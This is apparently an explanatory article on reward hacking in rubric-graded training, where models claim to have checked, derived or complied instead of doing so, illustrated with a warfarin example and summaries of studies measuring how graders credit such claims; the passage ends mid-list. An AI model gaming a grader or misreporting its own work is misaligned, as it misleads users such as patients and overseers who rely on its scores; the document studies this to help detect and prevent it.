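# Claiming to Meet a Rubric Criterion Instead of Meeting It

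## What is the difference between meeting a criterion and claiming to have met it?

Rubric-based grading is a method for marking answers that have no single correct form. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but it can't check medical advice or a summary of research in the same way. For these tasks, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. Researchers and companies use the scores to compare and train models. However, an answer can earn marks by claiming to meet a criterion without meeting it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task being scored.

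Suppose someone writes, "I take warfarin and my knee is sore. Can I take ibuprofen for a few days?" Warfarin thins the blood. One model replies, "I checked for interactions with your other medicines. Keep to the dose on the packet, and see a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week."

Another replies, "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of serious bleeding, so don't take it unless the clinic that manages your warfarin agrees. Paracetamol is usually safer. Black stools or bleeding that won't stop need urgent care."

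The first reply reports work, while the second gives what that work would have found, without mentioning any checking. A person can act on the second reply. The first reassures them, but they are still about to take the wrong tablet.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Grading starts from the prompt and its criteria, each with a weight. In HealthBench, a large set of health conversations, physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out. A positive weight rewards something the answer should have. A negative weight penalises a fault, and here "yes" means that the fault is present. The grader reads the answer and returns a yes or a no for each criterion, and a short calculation turns those verdicts into one number. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*,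 a study of how to prepare models for this kind of training, write it as:

R = (sum of w_j g_j) / (sum of the positive w_j)

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and g_j is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1. An answer with serious faults can score below zero.

Here is an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question. The positive weights add up to 20. The first reply appears twice because its score depends on whether the grader accepts its opening sentence without checking it.

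| Criterion | Weight | First reply, claim accepted | First reply, claim refused | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for interactions with the user's other medicines | +8 | yes | no | yes |
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +6 | no | no | yes |
| Names a safer option for the pain | +4 | no | no | yes |
| Tells the user when to see a doctor | +2 | yes | yes | yes |
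| Lets the user go ahead with ibuprofen unsupervised | −5 | yes | yes | no |
| Score R | | (8 + 2 − 5) / 20 = 0.25 | (2 − 5) / 20 = −0.15 | 20 / 20 = 1.00 |

The sentence "I checked for interactions with your other medicines" is worth 0.40 if the grader believes it. The second reply still scores much higher, but only because half of the positive points are for the bleeding risk and the safer option, and the first reply addresses neither. If those criteria had instead been "considers the risk of bleeding" and "considers safer options for the pain", the first reply could earn those ten points too by adding "I also considered your bleeding risk and the alternatives". It would then score 0.75 while still leading a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen.

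*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general property behind this as compensation, meaning that in a weighted sum, easy criteria make up for a critical one that the answer misses. Other formulas change how much a claim is worth. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also give points for every fault an answer avoids and divide by the total of all the weights, which is 25 in the example. The claim is then worth 8/25, or 0.32. In *AdvancedIF*, a Meta project on following complicated instructions, He, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the first reply gets 0 with or without its claim, and a false claim raises the reward only when it covers the last unmet criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the weighted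 sum alongside a method that uses no sum. The grader receives the whole rubric and returns a single overall score, so nobody can tell how much any one sentence earned.

In training, the grader's score is used as the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm is often GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. The reward is one number for the entire answer, so it doesn't show which sentence earned the points.

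### Content criteria and process criteria

Four of the five criteria in the table are content criteria, which a reader can check by looking for specific content in the reply. A typical real example, from a science rubric that Wang and colleagues reproduce, gives ten points if the answer explicitly states that the pH of pure water changes with temperature.

"Checks for interactions" is a process criterion, meaning that it requires an activity, as do criteria that use "considers", "verifies", "reviews" or "ensures". A text can contain only a report of the activity or the result it produced, so the grader has to decide which of these is enough to meet the criterion.

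Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a system that writes rubrics automatically, built a screening step around this problem. A model looks through each draft rubric for criteria that test whether an answer "declares" a method when they ought to test whether it carries the method out. Their example of a bad criterion is "Provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures". An answer can print the right formula and never compute anything with it. (The screening model also proposes a rewritten criterion.)

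The criterion "considers edge cases" can be read in at least three ways. Suppose the task is to write a function that splits a restaurant bill equally, and the edge case is a table with no diners, which makes the program divide by zero. If the criterion requires only a mention, any answer passes if it includes the line "I considered edge cases such as an empty table". If it requires an activity, a model passes if it thought about the empty table while working, whatever it wrote in its answer. If it requires a result, the code passes if it handles zero diners without crashing.

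A response can meet any one of the three readings without meeting the others. Code with a proper guard and no commentary fails the first and passes the third. A model might think about negative bills, rightly decide that the restaurant's till already rules them out, and leave no sign of having done so, which passes only the second. Most people who write such a criterion probably care about the result, but the wording doesn't make that clear. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the exploitation of rubrics to this kind of gap. They observe that criteria usually define what to evaluate but not how to evaluate it.

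The ambiguity can also lower a good answer's score. The second reply about ibuprofen never uses the word "check", so a grader that took the first criterion as a request for a mention would withhold eight points, reducing the score from 1.00 to 0.60. *RubricArmor* (2026), by contrast, instructs its grader to judge by "the actual answer rather than claims of compliance". That rule is sensible, but with a process criterion the grader still has to work out what in the answer would count.

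Some criteria only appear to require content. A research rubric that Wang and colleagues reproduce gives ten points to an answer that discusses the role of a certain training step, but a paragraph can mention the step and call it important without explaining its role. Other criteria can encourage fabrication. Tkachenko and colleagues warn against demanding specific figures or citations that are neither in the prompt, nor derivable from it, nor common knowledge, because a grader that checks only whether they are present will reward made-up ones. Content criteria are therefore better at excluding answers that merely claim to have done the work than at excluding fabricated results.

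*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between mechanical and semantic criteria. A criterion is mechanical if a program can compute the verdict from the text alone, as with a word limit or a forbidden term, and semantic if someone has to read the text and judge. Claiming to meet a word limit doesn't change the word count, but a grader judging a semantic criterion reads the claim and the evidence in the same text.

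### The forms the behaviour takes

Wang and colleagues drew up a list of these behaviours for a stricter grader, and examples from several projects fit it well. In the most blatant, the answer declares itself complete or correct: "This response is accurate and covers everything you asked." Early in training, He and colleagues found their model doing this with lines like "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" Some declarations address the grader directly. One answer in Wang and colleagues' experiments ended "The response meets the rubric criteria", even though the policy never sees the rubric and so couldn't have checked its response against it.

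A second form is to describe work that nobody did. An answer might say "I compared the three trials and verified each figure against its source" but cite no trial and give no figure. The same answer from Wang and colleagues' experiments is an example. The task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, under an added constraint. The answer reported that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" but offered no derivation, and the grader gave it full marks.

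Another kind of answer only lists what it should cover, such as "Describe the main side effects, then explain when to call a doctor." It makes no claim about past work, and taken literally it is an instruction to someone else. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, one of Wang and colleagues' models wrote "Provide a quantitative example of 100,000 writes" without giving the explanation, and it also got every available point.

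In the last form, the answer repeats the criterion's words without meeting it. If the criterion is "explains how warfarin and ibuprofen interact", the answer might include "It is important to understand how warfarin and ibuprofen interact" but never explain the interaction. Shan and Shao's example is "I have ensured safety", which echoes the rubric with no safety reasoning behind it. A policy that has never seen the rubric can presumably still learn such phrases, because criteria tend to use a small, predictable vocabulary and a lucky guess at the wording raises the score.

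In practice the forms overlap, and each resembles something legitimate. Advice in the imperative is appropriate when the user asked what to do, and an outline is fine if the promised material follows. Wang and colleagues instruct their stricter grader to catch answers that substitute a claim for the thing claimed. They also tell it not to penalize legitimate advice and outlines, headings, summaries or plain bad prose, and not to let one self-congratulating sentence cancel real evidence elsewhere in the answer.

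Graders also give undeserved credit to answers that don't claim to have met a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found many cases in which the grader inferred a required statement from context and marked it as present, an error they call "implicit-as-explicit".

### Unsupported claims and false ones

A claim to have met a criterion is unsupported when neither the answer nor any available record gives evidence for it. It is false when the work didn't happen or the requirement isn't met. Checking the evidence is enough to show that a claim is unsupported. Often nobody can know whether it is also false, let alone a lie, because that requires knowing what really happened.

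An experiment in Bronder's *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) separates meeting a criterion from claiming to have met it. The model, Qwen3-32B, received a small table of candidates and had to decide whether exactly one of them qualified. One field that could matter read NOT_SUPPLIED. The model was told that this meant "unknown", that it must not guess, and that it could make a single tool call to reveal the value. Bronder's program determined whether the model needed the call by trying every permitted value in that field. If different values led to different correct answers, any definite answer given without the call was unsupported. The program could establish this without looking at the hidden value.

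In 64 cases where the evidence was needed, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck. Checking only for wrong answers would have missed those eleven. The puzzles were small and artificial, and the claims were about a table, not the model's own diligence, so we can't infer from the near-even split how often "I checked for interactions" is true. But accuracy and support are separate properties for that kind of claim too, and a grader can test for one without testing for the other.

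Showing that a claim is false is sometimes easy too. The Boltzmann answer also said that it was "at least 7000 words long", which a word counter could have checked. The claim was almost certainly false, because 7,000 English words usually come to more than 9,000 tokens (word fragments), and Wang and colleagues' grader could take in only 8,192 at a time by default.

An honest factual error is a different problem. If the reply had read "Ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding, so it is fine with warfarin", it would be dangerous and should lose marks on a content criterion. But the error would be a claim about medicines, which anyone with a reference book can correct, and not a claim to deserve credit for work. Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary mistakes and hallucinations from their list. The separation seems right, since better medical knowledge would fix this reply but not the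 one that says "I checked".

A model can truthfully report work that the reader cannot see. Suppose the model behind the first reply did query a drug-interaction database, but the query failed to match "warfarin" because of a misspelling. "I checked for interactions" is then true, though the reply is just as bad for the patient. The log supports the claim but the reply alone does not, so whether a claim is unsupported depends on which evidence is considered. A grader that treats every unexplained "I checked" as a lie will punish some models for accurate reporting.

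### Three places where the work could have happened

The possible evidence for a claim depends on where the model would have done the work. The simplest case is work done in the answer itself, such as a derivation, a comparison or a worked example, because a reader can see whether it is there. The models that Wang and colleagues trained could work only in the answer, since they had no tools and no separate reasoning stage. If one of them wrote that a distribution "is derived" but the text contained no derivation, the model had not done one.

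The second place is a tool record, the log that the surrounding software keeps when a model searches the web, opens a file, runs code or queries a database. Claims such as "I ran the tests" or "I verified the sources" can be checked against this log, including whether the tests passed and whether the search covered the right drug. If the model had no tools, no log is needed, because "I searched the interactions database" can't be true. Even when a log exists, graders often don't get it. The grader in Rubricon receives only the answer and one criterion, not the user's question. Wang and colleagues' grader receives the conversation and the criteria, and returns true-or-false verdicts without explanation.

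The remaining place where a check could have happened is private reasoning, the long passage of working that many current models write before the answer. The user usually doesn't see it, and the grader may not either. "I considered the edge cases" most naturally refers to this reasoning. Developers who keep the passage can search it, but it is weaker evidence than a log because the model wrote it and no outside system confirmed it. Some of a model's computation never becomes text, so a check that happened only there leaves no written record.

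A model may also reason about a check instead of running it. In one of Bronder's archived cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the missing field could change the outcome. It then treated the unknown value as a no, against the instructions, and gave a definite answer without using the tool. An exploratory review of 34 such passages classed six as stating the likely result of the check that the model never ran. Bronder keeps that count out of the statistical findings because the coding records did not survive. Still, anyone looking for signs of a check in those six passages would have found a stated result, and only the tool record would have shown that the model never made the call.

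## How often do such claims appear in training, and how much score do they earn?

The earliest reports of this behaviour in training include examples but no counts. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first rounds, which covered only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without improving its answers, and the reward spiked so badly that further training was of little use. The team sorted the answers with unusually high rewards into recurring patterns. This is a good way to find out what a model has learned to do, but it can't show how often the model does it, because nobody reads the rest of the answers.

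In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) identify self-praise as one of the patterns. They give the example of an answer containing the line "The following advice is the most relevant", and write that such lines often convince the grader.

In November 2025, He and colleagues reported the same habit in Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from Meta. It called its own responses perfect and added lines such as "all instructions are followed". In a full example in their appendix, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers. The jokes should be in question-and-answer form and use numbers no higher than ten, and about half should involve fruit or vegetables, which the class has just been studying.

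The version of the model trained with extra criteria against self-evaluation writes five jokes without commentary. The version trained without those criteria adds a note after every joke. After one about a carrot, the note reads "This joke mentions the number 5 and incorporates a vegetable, carrots". After the last joke, it adds a paragraph that begins "I've made sure" and goes through the teacher's requirements again. It then writes that joke 2 "now mentions the number 3 explicitly", although that joke already began with "What has 3 apples", and prints the whole set twice more.

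The notes are mostly true. The carrot joke does mention a five and a carrot, so a grader who believed its note would be right. But the closing paragraph claims that "about half of them discuss fruits and vegetables", when four of the five jokes do. The version without notes missed this requirement by more, since all five of its jokes mention them. In this pair, the extra criteria removed the claim but not the mistake. The claim could still have earned the full reward under He and colleagues' all-or-nothing scheme if this was the only unmet requirement.

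A second example in the same appendix contains a plainer falsehood. The user asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. The model, which had trained against an off-the-shelf grader, wrote an invitation with fourteen. It then claimed "Total of 5 exclamation points used", listed eight, and added several rewrites. The answer that He and colleagues print for comparison has ten exclamation marks but makes no claim about them. They present these cases as illustrations and don't say how many answers were like this.

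### The largest measured effect

Wang and colleagues published the best measurement so far in October 2026. They trained small open models (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters) on RubricHub Science, a set of about 29,000 scientific and technical questions, each with a rubric. Every criterion has a positive weight, so scores run from 0 to 1. A larger open model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers.

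They prepared the models for reinforcement learning in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce fixed example answers. A 32-billion-parameter teacher that could see the rubric had written these examples. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every token. The teacher again sees the rubric and the student doesn't. They then used reinforcement learning with the same grader in both cases.

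After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the answers for words and phrases that mentioned a rubric or described the answer itself as correct, well structured, long enough or meeting a numerical requirement. Qwen3-32B then graded the flagged answers a second time, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone.

| | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
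|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Mean score, first grading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mean score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |
| Average loss per flagged answer | 0.57 | about 0.3 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Unflagged answers kept their first score, so the entire fall of 0.426 in the SFT run came from the 75.2% of answers that were flagged. On average, a flagged answer lost about 0.57 (0.426 / 0.752), more than half of the available marks.

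The flagged answers kept some of their score. Even if every unflagged answer had a perfect score, the flagged ones must have averaged at least 0.77 at the first grading, and they can't have averaged more than 1. After losing 0.57, they still averaged between 0.21 and 0.43, so they contained some of what the questions asked for in addition to the claims.

The Boltzmann answer, which got full marks without a derivation, is an extreme case from the SFT run. The question asked for the probabilities of different arrangements of particles when no two particles may sit too close together. Answering it requires writing down the partition function, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and deriving the distribution from it. The model only described these steps, writing "The combinatorial count is first presented, followed by the partition function Z".

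The model from the distillation run actually wrote out the sum:

Z = sum of exp(−β × (n_1 ε_1 + … + n_M ε_M)), taken over the arrangements in which neighbouring particles are more than D places apart

Here n_i is the number of particles in place i, ε_i is the energy of that place and β depends on the temperature. The probability of any one arrangement with energy E is then exp(−βE) / Z. This answer scored 0.648, which may be fair because the right formula isn't a full derivation. But it is hard to think of a marking scheme that would score it 0.35 lower than a description of a derivation.

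Perfect scores had become common by this point. In the SFT run's sample of 4,096 answers, eight per prompt, all eight answers got full marks for 41.2% of the prompts. Some of those answers were presumably better than others, but the rubric score no longer reflected the difference.

### How much of the drop comes from the claims

The distillation run is a control for the possibility that the second grading is just harsher, since a grader told to demand evidence will tend to give lower scores whoever wrote the answers. The run's answers went through the same search and the same strict second grading, and their mean score changed by only 0.005. The procedure therefore doesn't lower the score of every batch of science answers.

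The control is weaker than it looks from the two means, though, because only flagged answers were graded a second time, and in the distillation run those were 1.7% of all answers. Even if Qwen3-32B had given them all a zero, the mean could have fallen by at most 0.017. The run is therefore good evidence that ordinary science answers rarely trigger the phrase search, but little evidence about whether the strict instructions would have lowered the scores of the other 98.3%. The few flagged answers lost about 0.3 each. Perhaps they relied on claims too, or perhaps the strict instructions made the grader harsher, which the control was supposed to rule out.

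Wang and colleagues also ran an evaluation without this problem. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded every answer to 500 held-out questions under similarly strict instructions. After SFT alone, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.606 and the 7-billion one 0.682. Adding reinforcement learning raised these scores to 0.682 and 0.815. The models trained with distillation and reinforcement learning still did better, at 0.735 and 0.829, but the gap was much smaller than the one between 0.404 and 0.889.

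It isn't clear how to reconcile the two results. Wang and colleagues don't say which size of model produced the 75.2% figure. The evaluations used different questions and graders, and may have tested the models at different points in training. GPT-4o-mini also graded science answers fairly generously in tests by Mahmoud and colleagues that used ordinary instructions. For now, it seems safest to treat 75.2% as the result of one run at a late step, not the usual outcome of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

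The phrase search can miss unsupported claims worded in ways that aren't on its list, such as "every step appears above". An answer with such a claim would keep its undeserved marks, so the true mean could be lower than 0.404. The search can also flag a sentence about an answer's structure when a complete derivation appears just above it. This affects the scores less, because the second grading can leave those marks alone, but the 75.2% flagged may include answers whose claims were supported.

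A more awkward problem is that the same model, Qwen3-32B, did both gradings. It gave credit for these claims the first time and may have still credited some of them under the new instructions. It may also have denied credit for content that was present. Human grading of these answers would have helped check for both errors, but Wang and colleagues report none.

It is also unclear how much of the loss of 0.57 per flagged answer is due to the claims. A grader that has to find evidence for each criterion will also withdraw other undeserved marks, such as those given to a vague paragraph that makes no such claims. A more direct test would be to delete the claims from the answers and grade what remains under the original instructions.

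### Outlines in place of answers

In a separate SFT run, Wang and colleagues still showed the teacher the rubric, but they told it to write a complete answer and no longer mentioned maximising the score. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model developed a different habit, answering questions with instructions for how to answer them.

The answer about solid-state drives, which got all 30 available points, came from this run. At the end the model wrote "Provide a final answer that clearly states that defragmentation is unnecessary", so a reader still learns the conclusion.

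To count such answers, the researchers flagged any with at least five bullet points that began with a command like "Discuss" or "Provide". After 896 steps, this rule caught 42.6% of the answers. When Qwen3-32B regraded the answers and had to find the requested content in the text, the mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362. If the fall came entirely from the flagged answers, as it did in the first run, they lost about 0.74 each on average and kept at most about a quarter of the available marks. It makes sense that this loss is bigger than the 0.57 for answers that described themselves, because an outline usually replaces the real answer, while a sentence of self-description can appear alongside one.

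Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice. But in the distillation run they used for comparison, the rule flagged few answers and regrading hardly changed the scores.

This run also shows how much a count depends on what the researchers thought to look for. An outline needn't say that it is correct or complete, so the first phrase search could have missed many of these answers. The researchers had to notice the new habit before they could write a rule for it.

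### When the habit starts and what it does to the model

Neither of these runs shows exactly when the behavior became established, or what the model would have been like without it. A different group, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), studied both questions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by introducing the fault deliberately. They used two graders. One scored each answer against its rubric as usual, and the other checked only for a particular feature, in this case explicit self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward when it found it. A self-praising answer that earned 0.5 on the rubric would therefore get the same reward as a perfect answer without self-praise.

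The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and the other from HealthBench. The experiment provides a score without the bonus at every step of training. Because the researchers chose the bonus, it doesn't measure how often real graders make this mistake or how many extra points they give.

The researchers dated the start of the habit by two signs. The first was that the bonus raised the average reward by around 0.1, which means about a fifth of all answers received it. The second was that self-praise appeared in a sizeable share of the top-scoring answers, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. Both signs were present from about step 478 in the instruction-following run and step 460 in the health run. Over the next 100 steps, the habit's frequency rose by at least 40%.

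The same team planted other bonuses, and those the model learned to exploit all took fewer steps than self-praise. A bonus for polite or reassuring sign-offs took 68 steps in the health run, and bonuses for favoured words took 91 and 116. Self-praise may have been slower because the answers that contained it early in training tended to be worse. Step counts don't carry over exactly to other projects, because batch sizes and learning rates differ. Still, a developer who had stopped either run at step 400 and read the answers would probably have concluded there was no problem.

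Training with the self-praise bonus made Qwen3-4B worse at both IFBench, a test of instruction following, and HealthBench. Its IFBench score fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, whereas training on the clean reward raised it to 33.3. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 with the bonus and rose to 47.4 with the clean reward. The self-praising model also did worse on these tests than any model trained with one of the other bonuses.

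Not every benchmark showed the decline. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following run scored 10.5, while the model trained with the clean reward scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the grader in such comparisons may reward some of the same patterns. In the health run, the self-praising model scored lower than the clean one, 8.5 to 10.6, so this may not be a general rule. Still, a developer who relied on a second model-graded test could have missed the decline.

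People seem able to recognise the habit reliably. Five of the study's authors read 120 answers from four of the runs, including both self-praise runs, without knowing which stage of training each came from. They marked the planted feature as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 of the answers, and only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant". This is a favourable test, because the readers worked on the study and knew which feature to look for. Still, it suggests that a few hundred answers from a run like the one with 75.2% flagged would be enough for a decent human count.

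### Larger models and a second natural count

These figures come from small models, and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. The reports on Llama 4 Maverick and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model show that the behaviour also occurs in larger models, but not whether it becomes rarer as models improve. No comparable count for a frontier model was found. The companies that train such models are well placed to make one, since they have both the answers and the grades.

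The closest evidence on model size concerns undeserved credit in general. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly started to accept and showed the same answers to three frontier models. At first, all three models rejected about 39% of these new credits. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes. So using a larger policy, at least up to 32 billion parameters, did not prevent undeserved credit.

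However, that measurement covers every kind of undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases from their four main runs by the grader's mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. None of their categories is for claims of work. Some of the cases may well involve such claims, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many.

Liu and Wang provide a second count, from training with no planted bonus for self-praise. They compared several policies, including two trained with GRPO on rewards from different rubric-based graders, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM. On a test of 1,200 prompts with multiple constraints, the Rubric-ARM policy stated that it had complied in 228 answers, or 19%. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, it ended 56 answers with a claim of compliance, while the Rubric-RM policy did so once. No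 other policy in the comparison showed the pattern on a similar scale.

The 19% and 75.2% rates come from different tasks, training and counting methods, so they shouldn't be read as the low and high ends of a normal range. It is more useful to compare Liu and Wang's own two policies, which were trained with the same learning algorithm but different graders. Claims of compliance were common in one policy's outputs and almost absent from the other's.

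On IFEval the claims couldn't earn anything, because a program checks the answers, and the extra text seems to have lowered the model's score. The Rubric-ARM policy failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters, against 34% for the Rubric-RM policy. IFEval also has a lenient mode that tests each answer again without its first line, its last line or its markdown emphasis, and this mode raised the Rubric-ARM policy's accuracy by 12 percentage points. In those cases the answer was fine, but the text around it broke the rule. Some of that text was headings and bold opening lines, but a closing claim can also break a rule. For example, if the user asks for lowercase only and the model ends with "This response follows all instructions", the capital T makes the claim false.

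## Why do model graders credit the claim?

Claims of compliance were common under one of Liu and Wang's graders and rare under the other, so the grader seems to matter a lot. A grader might credit "I checked for interactions" because the answer offers no other evidence, or because matching words is easier than judging substance. It might also infer what the answer leaves out, or accept the claim as true. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same verdict, and some have much better evidence than others.

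### The grader has only the text

Suppose two models both write "I checked for interactions with your other medicines", but only one looked up warfarin and ibuprofen in a database. A grader that receives only the replies sees the same sentence in both, so even a more capable grader couldn't tell which model checked. Whether the grader credits both claims or neither, it will be wrong about one of them.

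The usual yes-or-no format adds to the problem because it has no verdict for text that doesn't show whether a criterion is met. Wang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both use this format. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric grading, adds a third verdict, CANNOT_ASSESS, for answers that give too little information to judge a criterion. That would be the right verdict on a bare "I checked", although the developer still has to decide how many points the verdict is worth.

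This explanation is hard to dispute for claims about unseen work, but it doesn't account for the Boltzmann answer, where the grader could have detected that the derivation was missing. It also doesn't explain the fall from 0.830 to 0.404 when Wang and colleagues instructed the same grader not to credit claims alone, since the grader was given the same text both times.

### Checking substance takes more work than matching words

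A grader can decide whether an answer "explains how warfarin and ibuprofen interact" by looking for the two names near a word like "interact", or by checking whether the sentences explain the interaction. The two methods usually give the same result on ordinary answers, because people who use those words together tend to be explaining something.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the weighted-sum reward. Adding the name of a specific item, with no analysis of it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, which is within the noise, since a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point. Mentioning only the general topic did not raise the reward, which suggests that the reward depended on a recognisable term and not just relevant-sounding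 prose. Some of the 7.3-point gain may be legitimate, because naming an item is enough to meet a criterion that asks only for the name. The test also did not measure the effect of claiming to have done work, because the edits added only terms.

Many graders also have little room to grade more carefully. Wang and colleagues' grader has to mark the whole rubric in one reply of at most 512 tokens, under the instruction "No explanations". *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when one prompt covers several criteria, changing their order changes the scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid the halo effect, where a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. A closing line such as "all instructions are followed" seems well suited to producing this effect across a whole rubric, but this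 is a guess.

Evidence is mixed on whether graders do better with more room to reason about each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues required an explanation before every verdict, and their weaker grader still often gave credit where better models did not. They also tried grading each criterion separately on a set of medical answers that experts had marked, and agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Those answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had never trained against the grader, so they probably contained few claims written to win credit from it. Still, the result is evidence that grading criteria separately doesn't fix graders in general.

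Time to think seems to matter more, at least in mathematics. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked three small commercial models whether answers to 40 competition problems were right. When the models saw only the final answer, they were correct 55% of the time if they had to reply at once and 85% of the time with a 256-token scratchpad. The researchers had picked the problems so that quick verdicts would be wrong on about half of them, which exaggerates the gain. When the models also saw the written justification, the scratchpad raised their accuracy only from 85% to 91%.

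Wang and colleagues' second grading supports the same conclusion. The new instructions required the grader to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and a script then cancelled credits whose quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. The grader's new verdicts alone brought the mean down to 0.422, and the script took off only another 0.018. So Qwen3-32B could recognise most of these empty claims but didn't under the first instructions. The new instructions both warned it about claims and made it look for quotations, so we can't tell which change lowered the mean.

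### Graders fill in what the answer leaves out

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed study of what graders credit by mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training grader's came from the graders.

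To choose the training graders, the researchers first compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The table shows each kind of disagreement as a share of all of a candidate's verdicts.

| Grader | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
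| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every grader gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit, but it also had more than twice as many chances to do so, because the untrained policy earned only about 30% of the available credit by the panel's marking. Allowing roughly for that, GPT-OSS-120B was not lenient. It credited about 7% of the criteria it should have refused and refused about 11% of those it should have credited. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards credit in science but not in medicine. Qwen3-30B-A3B was much more lenient, crediting around half of the criteria it should have refused and almost never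 refusing one it should have credited. Wang and colleagues' grader, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same generation of models, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

The panel makes mistakes too. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 against the marks of medical and science experts on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel, scoring just over 80 in both, so it may sometimes be right when they disagree.

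The share of undeserved new credits, which the researchers measured every 25 steps, covers 300 test questions per subject and counts a credit as wrong only if all three panel models reject it:

share wrong = (total weight of new credits that all three reject) / (total weight of new credits)

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credits that were mistaken rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Requiring all three to agree makes these figures conservative. But they describe only new credits, not the whole score, and a criterion that loses credit between checkpoints is counted again each time it regains it. Once a policy has stopped making real progress, a larger share of its new credits is bound to be mistaken.

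The mistakes coincided with a loss of quality on an outside test, HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1. The medical policy started at 0.214. The version trained with GPT-4o-mini rose to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the version trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 by the end.

For each of the 53,447 wrong credits, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training grader's reason for saying yes and the panel's reasons for saying no, and wrote a sentence about what had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three groups of similar size:

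- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer with only some of them. For example, it might ask for the risk of bleeding and a safer painkiller, and the answer gives only the risk.
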